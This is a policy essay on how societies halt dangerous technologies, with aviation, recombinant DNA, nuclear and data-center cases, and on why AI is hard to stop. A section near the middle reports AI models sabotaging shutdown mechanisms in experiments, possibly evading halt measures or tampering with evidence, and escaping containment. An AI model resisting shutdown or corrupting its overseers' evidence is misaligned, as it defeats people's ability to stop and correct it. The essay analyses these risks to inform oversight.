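# How societies can halt dangerous AI development: laws, public monitoring and collective decisions

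## What it takes to stop a technology

A small number of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers, officials and many of the companies' own employees have warned that such a system could one day cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, disabling a power grid, or escaping human control. Governments have grounded aircraft, shut chemical plants and suspended driverless taxi permits to stop dangerous technologies, but they have had much less practice with AI. If credible evidence appeared that an AI system could soon cause a catastrophe, who could stop the system, and how?

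### Training, release and operation

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on when developers should publish their models, describes weights as the parameters that define how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A developer produces the weights in a training run, a computation that can occupy a large data center for months. The computing power used is called compute, and lawmakers usually measure it in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

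Much of the argument about halting AI development concerns what the most advanced systems could become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. One feared route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building its more capable successors.

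A halt is any decision that stops the training, release or operation of an AI system, for any length of time. A pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or when set conditions are met, while a ban has no planned end. The effects of a halt depend heavily on which activity it stops. Stopping a training run means getting one company to shut down work in data centers it owns or rents. No customer loses a service, but the company still has the last saved weights and can resume the run from them. Blocking a release keeps a finished model from the public, but the developer's staff can still use it, including to build the next one.

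A company can release a model by keeping the weights and selling access over the internet, which it can later cut off. Or it can publish the weights for others to reuse and modify, and then no order to stop will reach everyone who has a copy. Stopping operation means ending inference on a model that people may already depend on, perhaps while it is halfway through a task.

### From a warning to a restart

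On November 4, 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo jet lost its left engine during takeoff at Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed. Fifteen people died, twelve of them on the ground, according to *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (aero.de, 2026). The response is a fair model of a successful halt, and it followed the steps that any halt requires.

Someone must first detect the danger. At Louisville, the wreckage made it obvious. With AI, the first sign may be a test result that only a company's staff or an evaluator (a person or body that tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) can see. People disagree about whether companies should have to look for such signs, and publish them, before any harm occurs.

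The news must then reach people who can act. One channel is an incident report, which notifies an authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. But *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims, notes that reports can take days, weeks or months to enter the existing public databases.

The next step is deciding to halt. The trigger is the evidence or event that allows or requires a halt, and the hard part is setting how much evidence to demand. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted before it knew why the engine had come off, because the same unsafe condition was likely to exist in other aircraft of the type. Investigators later traced the accident to a broken bearing.

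On Friday, November 7, the manufacturer, Boeing, recommended that the three airlines flying the MD-11 suspend operations, and UPS and FedEx did so that night. The FAA's order on Saturday made the voluntary stop mandatory, as the freight-industry outlet FreightWaves reported in *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection*. The order was easy to carry out because only 57 of the aircraft were flying, 53 of them with UPS and FedEx, according to Air Cargo News. Compliance was also easy to check, since nobody can fly a wide-body jet in secret. In AI policy, checking that another company or country is keeping to an agreed limit is called verification.

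A pause also raises the question of when work may resume. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* prohibited flight until operators had inspected each aircraft and made any corrections by a method the agency approved, but it gave no date. In April 2026, McGarvey (2026), a member of Congress, urged the FAA to ground the type permanently, which would have turned the pause into a ban. By late June, FedEx was flying its MD-11s again, according to a headline that aero.de carried beside *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026).

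### Four questions about any stop

Talk of stopping AI often turns to a "kill switch". The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the phrase misleads, because it makes an institutional problem look like an engineering one. A switch is useless unless someone has the right to press it and a reason to. Perez breaks any stop into four questions:

- What can people technically interrupt, how fast, and with what side effects? (Perez calls this "technical affordances".)
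- Who has the authority to order or carry out the stop, and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify it?
- Whose knowledge counts in making, confirming or contesting the decision?

Perez compares an escalator, a chemical plant, a railway and AI agents to show that the answers get harder as the technology does. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. The deployer is the company or person who puts the agent into use.

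| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can people interrupt? | A button stops the steps at once, as a rule safely | Only a staged shutdown is safe | One train's stop affects the others on the line | Several partial stops exist; none halts everything |
| Who has authority? | Anyone present | Trained operators, agencies, courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator each hold a part |
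| What evidence suffices? | A hazard in plain view | Readings past limits set in advance | Signals defined in rulebooks | Largely the company's own judgment, on evidence the system may corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Certified experts' and regulators' | Passengers' and staff's | Developer, deployer and user each know a fragment |

Good answers to all four questions do not guarantee that people will stop a technology. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. The escalator had a marked stop button that anyone could press, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later.

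Stopping a machine does not always make it safe, either. In 2013, a parked oil train caught fire near Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut down its locomotive, which cut the air supply to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. An AI agent stopped mid-task leaves behind scheduled jobs and sent instructions that can still take effect.

### What has stopped harmful AI so far

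Perez also measured how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms and near harms. Its May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model read the same reports, without seeing the other's answers, and recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez fixed the coding rules before the coding began, and fixed the procedure for settling disagreements before applying it to the full set. Perez then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

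In 972 of those incidents, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system before the harm was complete. Later withdrawals did not count. When a security robot ran into a small child in a Silicon Valley mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol, Perez counted no stop, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. Institutions stopped the system in most of the remaining 241 incidents. Companies and other private bodies did so in 76 cases, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the true kill switch, stopped it in the other 32.

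Nothing was stopped in the other 972 incidents, though none was coded as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340, somebody had a stop available and did not use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but an ingredient was missing. In 506 of these, the missing ingredient was legal or institutional authority, and in the other 126 the technology to make the stop did not exist. Perez's typical case of missing authority is COMPAS, software that scored how likely defendants were to reoffend. American courts went on using it for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, because no body was responsible for suspending it.

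The split depends heavily on the kind of harm. The missing element was authority in 92 percent of the economic cases, 90 percent of the societal ones and 83 percent of the informational ones, such as deepfakes. The figure was only 20 percent for physical harms and 14 percent for agentic systems, where the technical capacity to stop was usually missing instead. These last two figures are more relevant to catastrophe than the overall total, since the feared cases involve physical damage, autonomous systems or both. But the evidence behind them is limited. Only 35 of the 632 cases involved agentic systems, and of the 30 of these that lacked the technical capacity to stop, 23 were vehicles or robots and six were software agents.

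The large share of legal gaps also depends heavily on how one classifies harms from AI-made content spread through platforms, as Perez acknowledges. Perez's rules automatically classed these harms as legal gaps, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. That is defensible, but Perez also notes in the rules that no one can reliably screen out such content beforehand, which is a technical gap. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Reclassifying just those cases as technical would leave 257 legal gaps out of 632, a minority.

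The evidence on whether language models make reliable coders is mixed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, on material from 14 political science papers, recent models agreed with human coders about as often as the humans agreed with each other. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) found that models did worst on the features of a text that also divided human readers. Perez's question about feasibility appears to be one of these harder cases, since Claude and Codex agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent of incidents, compared with 80 percent for what had stopped a system.

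Agreement between the two coders doesn't prove they are right either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially the more accurate models. Perez reread 24 of the harder cases on which the two coders had agreed and found that five needed changing.

The database is also incomplete. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident is included only if someone detects a harm, recognises AI as the cause, records it and reports it, and the report then reaches the database and falls within its scope. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that the entries come almost exclusively from English-language media. Cases where people stopped an AI system without publicity are left out, so the 80 percent describes publicised failures and probably overstates how rarely people stop AI in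 general. A different omission matters more for catastrophes. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that companies have little incentive to report problems they find while developing and testing a model, which is when one would hope to catch the worst ones.

### What the rules require

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including national and state laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the European Union's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's law on AI. The requirements in the European act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law apply to an AI system in operation, while the others apply only to a service or its use. Unlike the FAA's order, none of the forty specifies who may allow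 a stopped system to resume, or on what evidence.

Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and treating them as one entry would change the count to seven of 28. The survey also leaves out general powers that a government might use against AI. In June 2026 the United States used an export-control order, which did not rely on any AI statute, to get two of Anthropic's models taken offline. So a government without a law for stopping AI may still be able to act, but it will have to improvise under time pressure with a power designed for another purpose.

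### Why AI is harder to stop than a machine

Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them quickly, whereas an airline cannot copy an MD-11. Further training can also make a copy hard to recognise. Perez describes the trouble this has already caused regulators. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement as proof, because an outsider cannot readily confirm that a model is gone.

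Control over a working AI agent is also scattered. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt one: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors underneath, and the electricity supply. Different firms usually control these, sometimes in different countries, and stopping the agent at one place leaves activity at the others. If the developer stops the model from answering, instructions it has already issued may still go through. If the deployer shuts down the agent's server, the program can start again elsewhere. No instrument in the survey covers the servers, the processors or the power, or requires the firms involved to act together. Halting the agent at any of the six places also doesn't recall payments or messages that have already gone out.

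Finally, an AI system, unlike a train, may act to prevent people from stopping it. A sufficiently capable system could work out how people plan to halt it and evade those measures, or tamper with the evidence they would use to decide whether to halt it. In experiments, models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In August 2026, the Institute for Law & AI noted that three AI companies and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain agents in the preceding weeks (LawAI, 2026).

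It is unclear how common such behaviour is. The experiments use contrived situations, and Perez found only two resisting systems among the 1,213 incidents, though systems that are good at resisting might also be good at avoiding being recorded. Perez also points out that a model's output does nothing until ordinary software carries it out. People can revoke that software's passwords or cut its connection whatever the model produces, as long as the system cannot reach those controls.

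## The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 to 1977

In 1974, a group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, though the experiments had not hurt anyone and might never do so. Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces, usually so that a bacterium will copy the combination as it multiplies. Biologists feared that altered bacteria with resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make a toxin, or genes from cancer-causing viruses could escape from a laboratory and infect people.

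### Biologists defer their own experiments

The alarm started with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning in 1971. He was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. After one of Berg's students described the work at a course on Long Island, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack worried that the virus's genes could end up in *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium that biologists use constantly. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Berg consulted colleagues and that fall postponed putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria. Donald Fredrickson later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and had to write the government's rules.

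By 1973 such experiments had become much easier, because a newly isolated enzyme cut DNA so that its ends would stick to any other DNA cut the same way. At a conference in New Hampshire that June, researchers heard that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had used the enzyme to join two plasmids (small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria), each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a day in April 1974. Berg later recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell others to hold off.

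They did so in a letter in the journal *Science* on July 26, 1974, with eleven signatures, Boyer's and Cohen's among them. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have
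- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They asked researchers only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and they left the rest of the field alone.

Singling out antibiotic resistance was sensible because resistance genes can give an altered bacterium an advantage when antibiotics kill its competitors. Otherwise, bacteria carrying foreign genes usually grow more slowly than their natural relatives and die out. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) calculated that a strain growing 10 percent more slowly would shrink from 90 percent of a population to one part in a million in just over a week.

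Berg and colleagues conceded that they had few data, that they were acting on potential risk, and that some worthwhile research might never happen. Like the FAA, they set conditions for resuming instead of a date. The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading. They also asked NIH to form a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

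Scientists seem to have obeyed the moratorium almost completely. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records protests from many of them but calls the moratorium "universally observed". That is hard to verify because there were no inspections or penalties. The same history also wrongly states that no local controls on the research became law, when Cambridge did enact some. Still, several of the scientists best placed to do the experiments had signed the letter.

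### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

The meeting took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove, California. By NIH's count, about 150 people came, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 reporters and four lawyers. Berg had the final say on invitations, and the reporters agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist, opened the conference by warning that if the participants failed to agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

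Participants at the Asilomar conference concluded, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA work could resume if researchers matched the strength of containment to the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and restricted rooms, or biological, using weakened organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The participants advised against doing a few experiments at all for the time being. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) notes that the Academy's life sciences assembly approved the conference's report on May 20. Individual scientists were to follow the report until their governments produced rules.

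The general deferral ended after seven months, although hardly anyone had yet measured the hazards. The participants had relied on the second of the letter's two conditions, that there be a way to stop the molecules from spreading. NIH later acknowledged that confidence in containment rested essentially on scientists' judgment.

Turning the Asilomar principles into rules took another sixteen months. NIH's committee went through three drafts, and most of the people who wrote in to criticize one of them found it too lax. Fredrickson then put the proposal to a second committee that included advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, and issued the guidelines on June 23, 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment:

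| Level | Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal | Standard laboratory practice on open benches |
| P2 | Low | Limited access during experiments; cabinets for work that produces much airborne spray |
| P3 | Moderate | Separation from public areas; inward airflow; cabinets for all work with open vessels |
| P4 | High | A separate building or sealed area with airlocks, showers and treatment of waste and exhaust air |

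There were also three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 allowed a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required animal tests to confirm that the weakened strain was safe.

The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH (1976) pointed out when announcing them. Certain experiments with harmless-looking pieces of SV40 now required P3 or P4 containment, though Asilomar's wording would have allowed them with minimal containment. NIH also banned more types of experiment.

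The NIH guidelines applied only to NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded, and the penalty for breaking them was losing NIH funding. Other federal agencies later agreed to impose the guidelines on the scientists they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), but private companies remained free to ignore them. NIH had considered refusing to fund any recombinant DNA research, and rejected the idea partly because the experiments could continue with other money, in the United States or abroad. It had also considered legislation, which could have covered everyone, but worried that a statute would be slow to pass and hard to revise, and Congress never passed one.

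### Cambridge claims a say

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in the crowded city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper, without mentioning recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces how the plan became a public controversy anyway. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and people worried about safety invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal review. A cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* then brought the dispute to the attention of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

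Mayor Vellucci had feuded with Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the parking shortage. But he also represented industrial East Cambridge, where residents had long resented having no say over hazardous workplaces next to their homes. The council held its first hearing on June 23, 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. Vellucci asked why the work could not take place in a remote P4 laboratory. The council's authority came from public health law, which let Massachusetts towns remove "causes of sickness" and applied to experiments regardless of who funded them.

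After a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work in the city, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) says it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The contemporary account is more convincing because Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, wanted a much broader halt and was complaining that lower-risk work at Harvard and MIT could continue. Time's *Doomsday* likewise reported that the two universities had agreed to the council's request to hold off on P3 research.

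The council also asked for a board to study the risks. In an August 6 letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why its members would be ordinary citizens. He had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral people because he expected the two sides to spend their time lobbying the neutral members. He thought an expert panel would be no better, because scientists themselves disagreed and few people who knew the subject had an open mind.

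Sullivan's list had nine people, including the health commissioner, a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nurse, an infectious disease physician and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. Not all of them were new to the dispute. Scheffler identifies one member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, as sympathetic to Science for the People.

The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' safety committees. According to Cambridge Day, its members met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides as a jury would. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. Meanwhile, the council unanimously extended the moratorium for three months, Strike reported in *Council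 Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*.

The members unanimously recommended allowing the research, with more safeguards than the NIH required. They also argued that such decisions should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They wrote that, as outsiders, they had never worried about whether the universities would lose grants or staff. When the council received the report in January 1977, Mayor Vellucci tried to extend the moratorium by 90 days but got only 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci then proposed a total ban, which failed.

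On February 7, 1977, the council adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA work in the city, whoever funded it. All P3 experiments required at least EK2 organisms, and the city banned any experiment that NIH considered more hazardous. Each institution had to check its altered bacteria for antibiotic resistance, monitor whether they survived in its staff and report unusual illnesses. A new city biohazards committee would review every proposal, visit laboratories and give staff a way to report violations. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

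Time called these standards "only slightly more strict" than NIH's. Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained to MIT's provost that the ordinance forbade experiments NIH allowed. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow space at MIT or in New York until their laboratory was ready, and one, Walter Gilbert, took gene-cloning work to Britain to avoid delays. The city's new health commissioner was unmoved and argued that if sufficiently safe organisms did not exist, scientists had a reason to create them.

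### How good a model is it?

The biologists had unusually favorable conditions for a voluntary halt. Their field was small enough that one letter and one conference could reach its leading laboratories. Most of them depended on NIH funding, so the agency could enforce rules without a new law. They also acted before there was an industry to resist them. Companies began using recombinant DNA in earnest around 1980 and, by Scheffler's estimate, soon accounted for at least 95 percent of its use, mostly outside NIH's funding rules. NIH could also easily revise its guidelines as evidence came in.

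Government can also halt research by withholding money, even when researchers have not agreed to stop. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. NIH stopped 21 projects and later let ten of them resume as exceptions. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once the health department had a procedure for reviewing such proposals individually. The pause lasted more than three years, compared with seven months for the 1974 deferral, but it bound only people who wanted federal money, and officials could only ask everyone else to comply voluntarily.

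Historians have criticized the scientists of 1974 and 1975 for defining the problem too narrowly. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how a debate about the ethics of engineering human beings shrank to one about safety and regulation. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Asilomar did not include Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist and campaigner against biological weapons who could have explained the danger of such weapons. Even on laboratory safety, the organizers invited leading scientists but left out many of the people most exposed to the risks. A 1976 Science for the People survey of 150 technicians, students and others at MIT drew attention to poor training and a shortage of clean places to eat.

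Some of these criticisms have reasonable answers. Baltimore did ask the US arms control agency about weapons, and was told that the international ban on biological weapons already covered recombinant DNA. NIH acknowledged that altering human heredity would need wide public discussion, separate from its guidelines. The Cambridge board, which had no research of its own to protect, also put the "philosophical issues" outside its remit. A group can settle laboratory safety questions in four days or four months, but a debate over the ethics of changing human beings could have prolonged the halt indefinitely. The poor training and unclean eating areas are harder to excuse, because they were safety problems.

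Other critics think the scientists overreacted. Within a few years, researchers had completed more than 250 studies without any sign of harm, and NIH relaxed its rules. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* calls the fears "greatly overstated". Fredrickson argues that by restricting themselves, the scientists endangered the freedom their work depended on and set off five years of recriminations. According to the National Library of Medicine's more favorable account, the delay was short, and common rules helped the research move forward and calmed the public.

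The later findings don't make the caution unreasonable, since nobody had them in 1974 and the deferral delayed research by only months. But they limit what we can conclude from the episode. There is no evidence that the halt prevented a disaster. We also don't know whether it would have lasted through bad news. For example, if an early test had confirmed the danger, scientists might have had to give up promising work for years while others raced ahead.

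Oversight in Cambridge nearly disappeared once fears had eased. The city accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and by 1979 the biohazards committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. The mistake came to light when Biogen, a young biotechnology company, asked about opening a laboratory there. Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers preferred a city that had already fought over recombinant DNA to neighboring ones that might still do so. The company negotiated a new version of the rules with the city, and the council passed it in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

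## Public votes on nuclear power and data centers

In Cambridge, city councillors made the final decision about recombinant DNA, with advice from a board of citizens. Voters can also stop a technology themselves. In 1978, Austrians narrowly voted against starting up a finished nuclear power plant. In November 2026, voters in dozens of American communities decided whether to restrict data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI.

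### Austria's finished power plant

Austria began building a nuclear power plant in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 kilometers west of Vienna. Parliament had supported the project unanimously. Planners expected the plant to generate about a tenth of the country's electricity, and two more plants were to follow.

Opposition to the plant grew from 1975. The House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* describes how small local groups started public discussions through demonstrations, publications and letters to newspapers. In one of the first protests, eight people marched through Austria. In 1976 the government began a campaign to teach the public about the benefits and safety of nuclear power, but the campaign set off a debate that led to large demonstrations in 1977. The People's Party, the main opposition, then withdrew its support for the plant.

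In June 1978 Austria's chancellor, the Social Democrat Bruno Kreisky, decided to hold a referendum on starting the plant. He expected to win and wanted a public mandate, according to *before the referendum*, a page on the plant's website. Trade unions, industry and the chamber of commerce supported him. The plant was complete and had all its permits, according to *Austria’s 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* by PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group. PLAGE recalls that the strongest argument for voting Yes was that the country couldn't waste the money it had already spent.

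On November 5, voters rejected starting the plant by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, or 50.47 percent to 49.53. Turnout was 64 percent. The margin of 30,068 votes was less than half the number of blank and invalid ballots.

Parliament treated this tiny majority as decisive. On December 15 it passed a law against nuclear power in Austria, and the vote was unanimous, according to the conservation group Naturschutzbund. But for its first six years the ban was less final than it looked, because the plant was still there. Some politicians kept trying to reverse the ban, and the plant's owners did not give up until March 1985, when they agreed to wind up the company quietly and began selling the fuel rods and other parts. *after the referendum*, from the same website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 ended serious attempts to bring nuclear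 power back.

### The danger or the chancellor?

Some Austrians who voted No may not have been voting about nuclear power. During the campaign Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave people who liked nuclear power but disliked him a reason to vote No. The House of Austrian History reports that members of the People's Party campaigned especially hard against the plant after that.

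Supporters of nuclear power later argued that they would have won a vote on the merits. PLAGE admits that many opponents also found this "Kreisky effect" a plausible explanation for their surprising victory. It could easily have decided the result, which would have been reversed if about 15,000 people had changed sides. But Kreisky's hint that he might resign also gave loyal Social Democrats who feared the reactor a reason to vote Yes, and nobody knows which group was larger. Kreisky did not resign, and his party increased its majority at the next election, in May 1979, so the No vote was not a lasting rejection of the government.

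Some people who would have refused the plant in 1972 may have accepted it in 1978 because Austria had already paid for it. A vote on an AI model that had cost billions of dollars to train would have the same problem, which is a reason to hold such votes early.

Enforcing the result was about as easy as grounding the MD-11s, and nobody could move the reactor abroad. But some of the plant's trained staff found jobs in Germany's nuclear industry.

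### Forty-one votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided with restricting or opposing data centers in 40 of them, according to figures from the election tracker Ballotpedia in Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). Rogelberg's *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (2026) reports that another tracker, Redbud Consulting, counted 45 measures but also found only one exception. More than half of the measures came from citizens rather than elected officials, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

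The measures varied widely in strength:

| Type of measure | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Edgewater, Florida; Urbana and Piqua, Ohio | No new data centers |
| Ban above a set size | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | No data centers using more than 25 megawatts |
| Moratorium | Three measures in Maine | A six-month pause |
| Voter approval | One community in Wisconsin | Residents vote on any development costing more than $450 million |
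| Advisory question | Communities in Illinois and New Jersey | Officials learn what voters think but can ignore it |

The number of full bans is uncertain. Ballotpedia counted five, while *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes seven, five of them in Ohio. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Residents of Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, also voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

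The industry's one win came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where a measure failed by 325 votes to 105. It would have required an independent review, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by substantial evidence before the city could approve a large industrial project. It would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there. Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the new process would cost too much for a small city and would affect other businesses. Supporters blamed the defeat on a campaign against the measure, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

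Harwood's voters rejected a measure to add scrutiny of future projects, and they never voted on the data center itself. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, told Rogelberg that residents learned of the data center only about three weeks before construction began in September 2025. Hankey had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer that July. Applied Digital says it holds more public meetings than the law requires.

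Voters elsewhere were mostly worried about living near a data center. Jamil Davis, an organizer who knocked on doors in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up data centers and utility bills. Trapnell lists worries about water and electricity demand, land use and noise. *Data Center Restrictions Make the Ballot in Dozens of US Cities* (Thornton, 2026) adds air pollution, tax breaks for developers and secret agreements with officials. Before the election, the share of voters who told Quinnipiac they would oppose a new data center in their community rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September, according to Thornton.

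Some voters may also have wanted to slow AI down. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, so we can't tell how many were voting about the technology and how many about their electricity bills.

### Where the data centers go next

A town can stop a building through its authority over land. Julie Bolthouse, who works on land use for a Virginia conservation group, said in Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) that only local governments can turn a data center down, and that they judge one as they would a Walmart. Many of the November measures set limits on electricity, water, land or cost, which apply regardless of whether a data center is training a dangerous model or streaming films.

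A developer that loses in one town can also try another. After the election, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that investment would move to communities that remained open to it. Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, describes how this had already happened in Boulder City, Nevada. In May 2026 the city's planning commission voted 6–1 against a proposed data center on city land. In June a federal agency approved the Townsite Data Center on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city.

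States can take the decision away from towns. A 2025 West Virginia law exempts certain large data centers from local rules, including those on zoning and noise. Some companies also have sites in enough places to cope if one town refuses them. Herrera (2026), in *After the midterms, Big Tech’s AI data center problem*, reports that Oracle, which has sites across the United States and abroad, told investors in September that it had backup options.

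Local opposition still has some effect on the industry as a whole. According to the research project Data Center Watch, it disrupted at least 45 projects worth about $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Moving a project takes time, and other sites may be more expensive or have less power available.

State governments could do much more. Gina Hinojosa won the race for governor of Texas after promising a moratorium on data centers until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The market research firm Cleanview estimates that about 40 percent of the country's pending data center capacity is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction, according to Kump. Pauses on that scale could seriously limit how much compute American companies have in a few years. But they would do little about a dangerous model in the meantime, because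 companies could keep using the data centers they already have.

### What people say about slowing AI

Opinion surveys address more directly whether the public would support a halt to AI itself. Two surveys covered a pause, one reported in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and the other conducted by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Two others covered the speed of AI development, one reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the other an AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

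| Survey of US adults | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight (1,509 people) | July 30 to August 4, 2025 | Support for a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks | 67% in favor, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | Support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favor |
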